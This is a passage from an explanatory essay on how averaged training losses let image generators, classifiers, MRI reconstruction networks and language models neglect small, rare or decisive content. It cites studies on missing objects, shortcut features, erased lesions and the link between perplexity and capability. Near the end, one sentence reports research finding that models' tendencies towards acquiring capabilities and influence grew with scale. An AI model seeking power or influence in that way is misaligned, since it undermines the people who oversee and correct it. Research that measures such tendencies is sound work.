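| 10 | 4 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.92 | 3.96 |

If the model draws a sharp ball in the wrong place, it is penalized twice, once for the missing ball and once for the ball that shouldn't be there. With more than two possible places, a sharp guess is worse on average than drawing no ball. Drawing the ball faintly in every possible place is always best, but with k places its advantage over an empty frame is only 4/k. When the ball is very unpredictable, training therefore barely favors drawing it at all. More training can't sharpen the picture unless the model learns something that narrows down the ball's position.

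Language models mostly avoid this kind of blur. They assign a probability to every possible next token, so a model can give 50% to each of two words and then pick one, instead of producing a mixture of both.

Cross-entropy limits how strongly a hard-to-predict word can influence training. The gradient on the score of the correct word is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives it. A word with p = 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit and a gradient of size 0.5. A word with p = 0.001 has a loss of about 10 bits, but its gradient has size 0.999, only about twice as large. A hard word's share of the loss therefore overstates its influence on this part of the gradient.

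### Models that estimate their own uncertainty

A model that predicts quantities can also report how uncertain it is. For each input, it outputs a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, and developers train it with the loss

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½·ln σ²,

where y is the true value. The first term penalizes errors less when the model has reported high uncertainty, and the second stops it from reporting high uncertainty everywhere. The gradient on the prediction is

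(μ − y)/σ².

An error of a given size therefore counts 100 times less where σ is 1 than where it is 0.1. This is sensible if σ measures real noise, since a noisy measurement gives less information about the right answer than a precise one. Early in training, however, the model makes large errors on everything it hasn't learned yet, including things that are perfectly predictable. It can quickly lower its loss on these by raising σ, but this shrinks the gradient that would improve the prediction, so the errors stay large and σ stays high.

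Adjusting σ to match the size of each error reverses the usual effect of difficulty. Suppose the model has an error of 1 on one kind of content and 0.1 on another, and could remove both. Under squared error, the larger error produces a gradient ten times as large. Once σ has adjusted, the gradients are 1/1² = 1 and 0.1/0.1² = 10, so the smaller error produces the larger gradient. Training then mostly improves what the model already predicts well.

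Seitzer and colleagues (2022) described this failure in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* and proposed multiplying the loss on each example by σ^(2β), treating that factor as a constant when calculating the gradient. Setting β to 0 leaves the loss unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives the prediction the same gradient as ordinary squared error. At β = 0.5, the 100-fold difference above becomes tenfold. The choice of β is still a compromise, because σ alone isn't enough to distinguish real noise from something the model could still learn.

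### Easy features that displace harder ones

Common, predictable things can also be learned late if something easier to learn already gives most of the right answers. For example, a classifier may have to distinguish cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The colour of the ground is easy to learn and usually enough to identify the animal. Once the classifier uses it, learning the animal's shape can improve its answers only on the few photographs where the ground is misleading.

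A linear model with two features shows how large the delay can be. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, shape always indicates the right label, and colour indicates it a fraction a of the time. The model adds a contribution u from colour and a contribution v from shape. Under squared error, the gradient on v is proportional to 1 − (2a − 1)·u − v.

If the model learns colour much faster than shape, u quickly settles at (2a − 1)·(1 − v), its best value given the current v. Substituting this into the gradient gives 4a(1 − a)·(1 − v). Without colour it would have been 1 − v, so the presence of colour multiplies the speed at which the model learns shape by

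4a(1 − a).

| How often colour is right | Speed of learning shape, compared with no colour cue |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0 |

When colour is right 99% of the time, the model takes about 25 times as long to learn shape, even though every photograph shows the animal's shape. The speed of learning depends on how often the two features disagree, so an easy feature like colour can make the model learn a common feature as slowly as a rare one. The model eventually learns shape and stops using colour if colour is sometimes wrong and training lasts long enough. If colour is always right, nothing in training pushes the model to keep learning shape.

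In *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this kind of competition in deep networks, using synthetic images to control how well each feature predicted the label. When two features were equally informative, the networks tended to favour the one that was easier to read out from the untrained network. In some cases, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. A network can therefore favour an easier feature even when using the more useful one would lower the training loss further.

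Later training may not teach a network the features it missed. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) compared networks pretrained on a mixture of tasks with networks trained directly on one of those tasks. It found that once a network had encoded one set of features, it could fail to learn others that competed with them, and that fine-tuning did not restore the missing features. This goes further than the linear model, which always learns the harder feature eventually if the data contains exceptions. If this result holds widely, developers who want a model to learn a harder feature need to include enough exceptions from the start of training, because adding them later may not work.

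## What do image models leave out?

If training gives little weight to content that is small, rare or hard to draw, image models should leave that content out. These omissions are hard to spot because a picture of a church looks complete without people in front of it. Researchers find them by comparing thousands of generated images with thousands of real ones, or by having a model reproduce a photograph whose contents they already know.

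### Objects missing from generated scenes

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators at the time. A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator classifies as real.

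To compare whole collections of images, the researchers ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. They then compared the average area that each kind of object covered. The model Progressive GAN, when trained on photographs of churches, produced too few pixels of people, cars and fences. When trained on bedrooms, it again produced too few pixels of people, as well as of cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed only slightly from each other, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps.

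Better generators left out less. A single distance combining the differences for all kinds of object was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN, all trained on images of bedrooms. WGAN-GP drew too few pixels even of beds and curtains. StyleGAN got those right but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

These averages show that people are missing, but not what the generator draws in their place. To find out, the researchers took single photographs and looked for the closest image the generator could produce. Searching directly for the right random input numbers failed, because the generator had 15 layers and the search got stuck on poor matches. So they trained a second network to estimate those numbers from the photograph, and ran the estimate through the generator's early layers to get a set of intermediate numbers. They then made small, repeated adjustments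 to the intermediate numbers until the later layers produced the best match they could find.

The whole generator can't draw anything its later layers can't. If an object is missing even from this easier reconstruction, the generator probably can't produce it, unless the search failed to find it, though the search did reproduce the generator's own images almost perfectly.

The missing objects vanished rather than coming out blurred or distorted, and plausible background took their place, even when the photograph showed large human figures. In one reconstruction described in MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model's blind spots* (2019), two newlyweds kissing on the steps of a church disappeared, leaving a patch of wedding-dress texture on the door. The article reports that GANs also dropped signs and fountains. In it, Bau warns that a model may reach its numerical goals while missing the details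 that matter most to people.

A GAN's loss is not an average over pixels, so the small size of an object can't be the whole explanation. A simple calculation suggests another one. For any image, the best possible discriminator gives a probability of being real equal to

p / (p + q),

where p is how often the image occurs among real images and q is how often it occurs among generated ones. Suppose 20% of real church photographs include people, and a generator never draws people but is otherwise perfect. Each picture without people is then 1.25 times as common among generated images as among real ones. The discriminator gives it a 44% probability of being real, not far below the 50% it would give if the generator were flawless. A picture with a badly malformed person would get close to 0%. Until the generator can draw people well, leaving them out lowers its loss.

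This reasoning applies to anything difficult to draw, whether or not people care about it. Bau and colleagues found that the missing objects included fences and lamps as well as people, which fits that pattern.

### Concepts drawn too rarely or too often

By the early 2020s, diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, had overtaken GANs. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. The study took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a collection used to train such models, and had each model generate a new image from every caption.

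They did not start from a fixed list of objects. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the features that an image-recognition network extracts, which gave them a dictionary of 32,000 concepts. Any image then has an activation for each concept, a number that measures how strongly the concept is present. For concept k, their score is

δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated images − average activation in real images),

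where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. The researchers call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if its score is above 0.9. These thresholds correspond to a difference in average activation of about 2.2 in either direction, so a score of 0.1 does not mean that the concept appears a tenth as often.

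Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Of the four models, only Kandinsky also tended to leave out pans. Exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wooden background textures and the shadows under animals, which the models drew as nearly solid black. In all four models, the distribution of scores had a longer tail on the suppressed side.

Rare concepts tended to differ more between real and generated images than common ones did, as one would expect given that models learn rare content slowly. But rarity can't explain every difference. White space on a document covers a large area and is very easy to draw, yet all four models failed to reproduce it. The researchers suggest that the models' design or biases in their training data may be the cause.

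Some gaps were specific to particular models. Scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which are closely related, had a correlation of 0.82, but scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. If the training data alone determined what a model leaves out, these correlations should have been closer together.

Few people care much about DVD discs or bird feeders, so this study also fits the weak claim better, that training neglects whatever contributes little to reducing the loss. The study is limited because the recognition network can miss concepts too, and 10,000 images contain few examples of any rare concept. The four models were also well behind the best generators by the time the study appeared.

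The study also tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on which of two pictures people prefer. The concepts in its pictures matched those in the real images more closely than the original model's did. People's preferences apparently carried some information about content that the original training had left out or overdone, so training on them may be a remedy.

### Hands, faces and lettering

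Malformed hands were the best-known failure of early text-to-image generators. *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) counted flaws across the whole body. Annotators examined images of people from four generators (SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney) and marked every badly drawn body part and every figure with a missing or extra part. Of the 4,180 images in the validation set, 2,917 had at least one flaw.

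| Badly drawn part | All four generators | DALL-E 3 and Midjourney only |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 4,875 | 1,149 |
| Arms | 875 | 68 |
| Feet | 798 | 78 |
| Legs | 539 | 23 |
| Faces | 398 | 11 |
| Torsos | 43 | 0 |

Hands accounted for 65% of the badly drawn parts overall and 86% in DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, the two generators with the fewest flaws. Those two had almost stopped getting faces wrong. People surely care about faces at least as much as hands, so importance doesn't predict which of them a generator gets wrong. Hands are probably harder because fingers bend, overlap and disappear behind whatever the hand is holding, while every face has nearly the same layout. These counts show which parts were hardest for generators released by 2024, but they don't measure how often current ones fail.

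The researchers also tried to find the flawed pictures with HPS-v2 and ImageReward, two models that other teams had trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Both did slightly worse than chance, meaning that they would score a picture with a malformed person higher than one without more than half of the time. A score for overall appeal can evidently be high even when a person in the picture has a sixth finger.

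Lettering and small faces are often lost during compression, before the generator does anything. Most recent generators learn to produce the short codes of a separate compression model, an autoencoder, whose decoder turns each code into pixels. If the code can't represent a word clearly, the generator can't draw it clearly either.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, measured how much text in images stays readable after compression. They collected 6,000 images containing 76,126 words, all of which a text-recognition program could read in the originals. They then compressed and restored each image and ran the program again. The table gives the percentage of words that the program still read exactly right. The first row is a baseline in which the researchers only resized the image.

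| Compression model | Small words, 256 × 256 image | Large words, 256 × 256 | Small words, 1024 × 1024 | Large words, 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 86% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| LlamaGen | 0.2% | 12% | 3% | 68% |
| SDXL | 7% | 71% | 31% | 96% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 51% | 95% | 84% | 99% |

The results for small faces were similar. A face-recognition network compared them with the originals on a scale where 1 means no difference. In 256 × 256 images, small faces scored 0.07 with LlamaGen, 0.18 with SDXL and 0.52 with FLUX.1-dev. Resizing alone scored 0.85.

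Common measures of image quality can favor a model that keeps fewer words readable. One such measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is a logarithmic version of mean squared error in which a higher number means less error. For 256 × 256 images, SDXL's compression model had a PSNR of 21.7 decibels and kept 34% of all words readable. UniTok, a rival model, had a lower PSNR of 20.6 decibels but kept 45% readable.

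Wu and colleagues also tested whether lettering disappears because it is rare in the training data or because the code is too short, and found that the code's capacity mattered far more in this case. A compression model trained on ImageNet photographs kept 3.0% of words readable. Adding 230,000 images rich in text raised this to only 3.9%, while instead giving the model a code with four times as many entries raised it to 26.0%.

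Changing the training loss can also preserve more letters, without a longer code. In *InsightTok*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that text and faces fill so little of most images that the surrounding scene dilutes their training signal. They added a separate loss for text and faces. With it, their compression model kept 53% of words readable in 512 × 512 images, while the next-best model with a code of the same size kept 24%. Their own model without the added loss kept 31%, at practically the same average pixel error. The code could therefore hold many more of the letters than it did after ordinary training.

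In a smaller experiment, Yue and colleagues tested where the text was being lost. When they applied the new loss function only to the decoder, the share of readable words barely moved, from 23.5% to 24.2%. When they applied it to the whole compression model, the share rose to 40.6%. The letters were missing from the code the decoder received, so the problem was not how the decoder drew them.

The researchers then trained an image generator on the improved codes and had it write paragraphs of up to 300 characters on a blank background. It scored 96% on a measure of how closely the written characters match the requested ones. An otherwise identical generator that used LlamaGen's codes scored 80%. Janus-Pro, an earlier generator with a similar design, scored 32%. Most of the improvement over Janus-Pro therefore came from changes other than the new codes, probably the higher resolution and the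 synthetic images of text added to the training data.

Some of these problems are now solved. Compression no longer destroys large lettering in high-resolution images, since FLUX.1-dev preserves it almost as well as resizing alone does. Generators can also write a paragraph on a plain background with few mistakes. Very small words still come out poorly, as do small faces at low resolution. The progress came from larger codes, more pixels, more relevant data and losses aimed at the missing content, all of which the theory in the earlier sections would suggest trying.

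### Classifiers that don't need the object

An image classifier can leave something out in a different sense, by giving the right label without using the part of the image that shows the object. To look for such cases, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started with a complete image and repeatedly blanked out the pixels that contributed least to a trained network's confidence in its answer. They kept the last 5% of the pixels for CIFAR-10, about 51 out of 1,024, and 10% for ImageNet.

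They then trained new networks on these remnants alone and tested them on remnants of images they had not seen. The results for one CIFAR-10 network design were:

| Training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete images | 95.2% |
| The 5% of pixels chosen by the method | 95.0% |
| A random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people who looked at selected pixels from 100 images identified 19.2% of the images correctly on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the same design on complete images.

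The surviving pixels were often outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels that were enough for 90% confidence lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table behind it. In a photograph of a traffic light, they were in the sky. As in the TinyImageNet experiment, a network can identify a subject from what may look like very little to a person.

These results probably exaggerate how little of an image a classifier needs. A trained network picked the pixels after processing the whole image, so the pattern of surviving pixels may give away the label. The choice was also specific to that network. One network labelled 94.8% of test images correctly from its own chosen pixels, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% correctly from those pixels. But networks trained on the chosen pixels did well even when a network of a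 different design had chosen them, so the pixels do carry information that predicts the label.

The table is an easy cue for pizza, as grass was for cows. The problem shows up only when the surroundings change, so testing on more images from the same collection won't reveal it, because the same tables appear there too.

### Lost and invented lesions

The part of a medical scan that decides the diagnosis may be a small fraction of the image, and omitting it can harm a patient. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, studied models that convert one type of brain MRI scan into another with different contrast. They took 1,700 image slices, half of them with tumours, from a set of simulated scans and set 300 aside for testing. They used the other 1,400 to build 11 training sets, in which the share of target images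 with tumours ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained a model on each set with each of three methods, producing 33 models. A classifier with 80% accuracy then checked the converted test images for tumours.

CycleGAN, which learns from unmatched images, produced output that depended on the mix of healthy and tumour images among its training targets. It removed tumours from scans when the targets were all healthy, and drew tumours in healthy brains when the targets all had them. A second GAN, trained on matched pairs of scans, produced steadier diagnoses, although the tumours it drew still grew or shrank with the mix.

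The third method minimized the average absolute error per pixel and had the least bias of the three. It failed badly only when its training set contained no tumours. This is an exception to the pattern in the Pong example. A pixel loss on matched pairs compares each patient's converted scan with that patient's real one, so leaving out a tumour always increases the loss, and the tumours were much larger than the four-pixel ball. CycleGAN's main loss measures only whether the output looks like a typical target image. The researchers call their most extreme example a caricature, since few developers would train on such a lopsided mix, but a rare disease could be nearly absent from a real training set.

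A more common use of AI in MRI is to speed up scanning. A scanner measures the image's spatial frequencies, the patterns of coarse and fine variation that make up the picture, and collecting all of them takes time. A faster scan skips most of these measurements, and a neural network fills in what is missing based on what brains usually look like. It may therefore fill in healthy tissue where there is a lesion, or a lesion where the tissue is healthy.

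Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated how much a missing lesion affects PSNR. Let f be the fraction of the brain's volume that the lesion fills, and let r be the squared error inside the lesion divided by the squared error elsewhere. The lesion's extra error then lowers PSNR by

10·log₁₀(1 + f·(r − 1)) decibels.

A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about 6 mm across, fills around 0.007% of the brain. If erasing it makes the error there 100 times as large as elsewhere, PSNR falls by only about 0.03 decibels. Erasing a bleed of 5 cubic millimetres lowers PSNR by less than 0.002 decibels, too little to show up in a score reported to two decimal places. These numbers come from a formula with an assumed error ratio, not measurements of real reconstructions, so they show that an erased lesion could go unnoticed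 but not that this happens often.

Checking the reconstruction against the scanner's data does not help either, because the check compares only the frequencies that the scanner measured. The network can change anything that depends only on the unmeasured frequencies without affecting the result, and a faster scan leaves more of them unmeasured. Mai and colleagues also point out that a network's estimated uncertainty may be low exactly where it has removed a lesion, because the network assigns a high probability to healthy tissue there.

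In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration tested a reconstruction network on simulated scans. They inserted either a short line or a pair of dots into the white matter of artificial brain images. The task was to tell which one an image contained, which tests whether fine detail survives. Another neural network judged most of the images, after the researchers confirmed that its accuracy was close to that of four trained readers, none of them physicians.

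At 4.9 times the normal scanning speed, the reconstruction network, trained to minimize mean squared error, achieved a PSNR, the usual measure of image quality, of 33.9 decibels, compared with 28.4 for a conventional reconstruction from the same data. It also made marks 4 or 5 mm long easier to identify than the conventional method did. But the score for telling lines from dots was about 25% lower than with a full-length scan for 4 mm marks, and 5% lower for 5 mm marks. At 16.4 times normal speed, the scores were about 40% and 10% lower, and the network did no better than the conventional method on most mark lengths, despite a PSNR almost 7 decibels higher. In one image it turned a line into what looked like two dots.

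In this experiment, PSNR also varied between images of the same kind, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 decibels. That is more than ten times the 0.03 decibels that Mai and colleagues calculated for an erased stroke, so an average over many scans could easily hide such an error.

The best evidence about patients comes from reader studies, in which radiologists diagnose from the reconstructed scans, and the results are mostly reassuring. *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols* (2025) compared standard scans of 88 patients with AI-reconstructed scans taken at double and quadruple speed. Four radiologists found every case of bone marrow swelling at both speeds. They caught 98–100% of tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder joint, at double speed and 95–98% at quadruple speed.

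*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (2025) tested a newer AI reconstruction on a harder task, finding cancer that has spread to the brain. Three readers' overall detection scores averaged 0.842 with the newer method and 0.797 with an older AI reconstruction. The gain seems to have come mainly from fewer false alarms, because the share of real tumours that each reader found did not change significantly. Since both methods used AI, the comparison doesn't show whether either one loses tumours that a conventional scan would reveal.

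Few studies allow a direct check of whether pixel scores track diagnoses. Of the 263 studies of brain MRI that Mai and colleagues reviewed, only 18 clearly recorded both a pixel-based score and a reader's assessment of the same images. The review found one likely example of a fading lesion in real patients. Two radiologists reached the same main diagnosis from a two-minute AI-assisted scan as from a ten-minute scan in 65 of 66 pairs of examinations. In the remaining pair, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, 5 mm instead of 4 mm, so the network may not have been the cause.

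## Does better text prediction bring what people want from language models?

An averaged loss might suit text better than pictures. An important object in a picture, such as a ball, can take up only four pixels among thousands, but every word in a text gets its own term in the average, and writers leave out much of what doesn't matter. In late 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies disagreed about whether this average, called log-perplexity, tracks ability well enough to base safety limits on. Their published figures are some of the best evidence on whether lowering log-perplexity improves what people value in language models.

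### One word among many

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. One unit of loss is about 1.44 bits.

The invented figures below compare two models on the sentence "You should not take this drug with alcohol", treating each word as one token and starting from the second word.

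| Word | Model A: probability | Model A: loss | Model B: probability | Model B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| should | 25% | 1.39 | 35% | 1.05 |
| not | 50% | 0.69 | 10% | 2.30 |
| take | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| this | 40% | 0.92 | 55% | 0.60 |
| drug | 25% | 1.39 | 35% | 1.05 |
| with | 20% | 1.61 | 30% | 1.20 |
| alcohol | 50% | 0.69 | 65% | 0.43 |
| Average | | 1.09 | | 1.05 |

Model B has the lower loss, but if it wrote the sentence itself, it would put "not" after "should" only one time in ten. In a longer text, the word affects the average loss even less. In a leaflet of 1,000 words, cutting the probability of this "not" from 50% to 10% raises the average loss per word by only 0.0016. A model can make up for that by giving every other word a probability of 40.06% instead of 40%. The same arithmetic applies to the digit that separates a dose of 5 mg from one of 50 mg.

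The average can also change drastically because of something nobody cares about. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some real words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

### Small differences in loss, large differences in ability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for trusting average prediction loss anyway. He contends that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of text. On a sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

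These differences look tiny. In probability terms, the typical chance a model assigned to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The change from a chatbot that made frequent arithmetic mistakes to a system that does original mathematics happened somewhere within the last step.

One interpretation is that the loss barely reflects what people value, because an enormous gain in ability changed it by only 0.15. Another is that lowering the loss worked. OpenAI's researchers trained better predictors of text in general, and mathematical ability improved without their having to find the tokens that matter for mathematics and give them extra weight, although the published measurements are of code.

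Both readings can be right, because small errors compound. Suppose a proof has 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of its proofs, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 90%. If each step is a single token, the loss on that token falls from 0.010 to 0.001, which would be hard to see on a chart. Every step in this example is equally important, so a large gain in ability from a small fall in loss doesn't by itself show that training neglects important tokens.

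An older worry, from a comment on an AI forum, is that the abilities people want come only with the last small reductions in loss. A model can remove most of its initial loss by learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases, so any gain from reasoning has to come out of what remains. Suppose an ability affects one token in every 1,000, and acquiring it raises the probability of that token from 10% to 90%. The average loss then falls by 0.0022. A drop of 0.15 could come from almost 70 such abilities, or entirely from better guesses at variable names in code. Telling which requires breaking the average down by kind of token.

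*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a proposal by Barnett and Besiroglu in which a judge tries to tell a model's writing from a person's. With each token, an ideal judge gains evidence equal, on average, to the model's reducible loss. If that loss is 0.01 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln(100)/0.01, or about 460 tokens. Halving the reducible loss doubles this to about 920. Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write science papers indistinguishable from human ones would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

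Models were producing important mathematics less than three years later. Liu's calculation assumed only a larger GPT, and developers have since added other kinds of training. It also set a standard that useful work doesn't require, since the judge counts an odd turn of phrase as evidence just as it does a false lemma. A model can prove a theorem and still be easy to recognize as a model. Evidently, not all the abilities people wanted depended on eliminating the last of the loss.

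The timing of OpenAI's gains is harder to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the same data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the results for models released since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

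In gw's Shortform (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw objects to reading this as a new trend. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing power at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. Under either explanation, the loss fell and the models got better at things people value.

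### The same loss, different abilities

The strongest evidence against relying on average loss comes from models that predict text about equally well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that succeed at a task.

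oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists OpenAI models by loss and by a general index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5's loss was lower than GPT-4o's by 14 times that amount, but its index was only 10 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

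Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. But people who used both models would not have called them nearly equal. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from work after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

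Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning can score a whole answer. If one missing "not" makes a proof wrong, the model gets no reward, however well it chose the other words. Text prediction would count the same slip as one of hundreds of word predictions. But pretraining may not have neglected the abilities that appeared later. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting the model use it. If that is right, pretraining may already have given GPT-4o much of what o3 needed.

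Ivanov tried to separate the two contributions, using 19 open models that reason at length before they answer. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, from the release date and the log-perplexity of the underlying pretrained model. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

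Among models with the same log-perplexity, the formula gives a rise of 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so those at a fixed log-perplexity improved 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). By this estimate, about half of the progress came with better prediction and half without it. These two parts may not be independent, since a better predictor could also gain more from later training. Ivanov also doubts that one can safely apply the figure to the leading companies' closed models.

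Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a mismatch in the other direction, in which OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend while two broad measures of capability did not. In a lightly reviewed note, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use the extra text (output tokens) they write while working on a problem. So far, a given fall in loss has not brought a fixed gain in measured capability.

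Some of the mismatch could come from the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures don't correct for the change. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens and the total surprise stays the same, the average surprise per token rises 11%. That would raise a model's average from 0.91 to 1.01, a larger change than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small.

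Testing on code is probably less of a problem. A critic of OpenAI's chart argued that recent models look better on it because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov measured log-perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material newer than any of the models' training data. Results on the three correlated strongly, and using one rather than another hardly changed the estimate, although individual datasets agreed less consistently.

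Developers also decide what goes into the average when they choose the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because loss on one fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different texts. Better data was worth as much as 12 times more computing power, while better model designs and training methods were worth 3.7 times more. The loss function still took no account of importance, but people had gathered and filtered the text, which changes the frequency pᵢ of each kind of content, and they presumably kept more of what they thought useful.

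### Groups and tasks below the average

As the average loss falls, the loss on different kinds of text can fall at different rates. If the error on one kind shrinks with computing power C as C^(−a), and the error on another as C^(−b), then the ratio of the second error to the first changes as C^(a−b). This change is hard to see in the average when one kind is rare.

Suppose an uncommon dialect makes up 5% of the text and starts with an error of 2, while standard English starts with an error of 1. Let a be 0.10 for standard English and b be 0.05 for the dialect. A thousandfold increase in computing power cuts the error on standard English to 0.50 and the error on the dialect to 1.42. The average error falls from 1.05 to 0.55, which looks like excellent progress. The model improves for speakers of the dialect too, but its error on the dialect goes from twice its error on standard English to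 almost three times.

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) measured such gaps in 255 language models trained with between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. The gaps between academic subjects in a standard set of exam questions narrowed as models grew. Gaps between regional varieties of English changed differently depending on how many people speak each one. In text about risky AI behaviour, the models' tendencies towards acquiring capabilities and influence grew with scale, but those related to adversarial behaviour did not.

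These results don't support a general rule that models lag on the content people value most. People care about the exam subjects, and the weaker areas there caught up. The dialect results fit such a rule better, because a small population writes less text, however much it values its language. All 255 models were also tiny by 2026 standards, so the exponents may not hold for the systems people now use.

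Performance on individual tasks is even less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on 39% of tasks as models got better at predicting text. On the others, it could stay flat, jump suddenly, fluctuate or get worse. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the pattern.

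When performance on a task doesn't follow a smooth trend, a developer who knows only the average loss often can't tell what a model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who remarked about OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Larger models may still be better at such a task, because small models often score near chance on hard questions, and a curve that starts flat can rise later.

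### Averaging over the words that count

If averaging over all words hides the decisive ones, one remedy is to average over the decisive words alone. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for long documents in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* They wanted to know why perplexity is a poor guide to how well models use information from far back in a text.

Most words in a long document depend mainly on the few sentences before them. A model that has forgotten the first fifty pages can still predict them well. To find the exceptions, the researchers compared two probabilities for each token:

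gain = ln P(token | all the preceding text) − ln P(token | only the most recent text)

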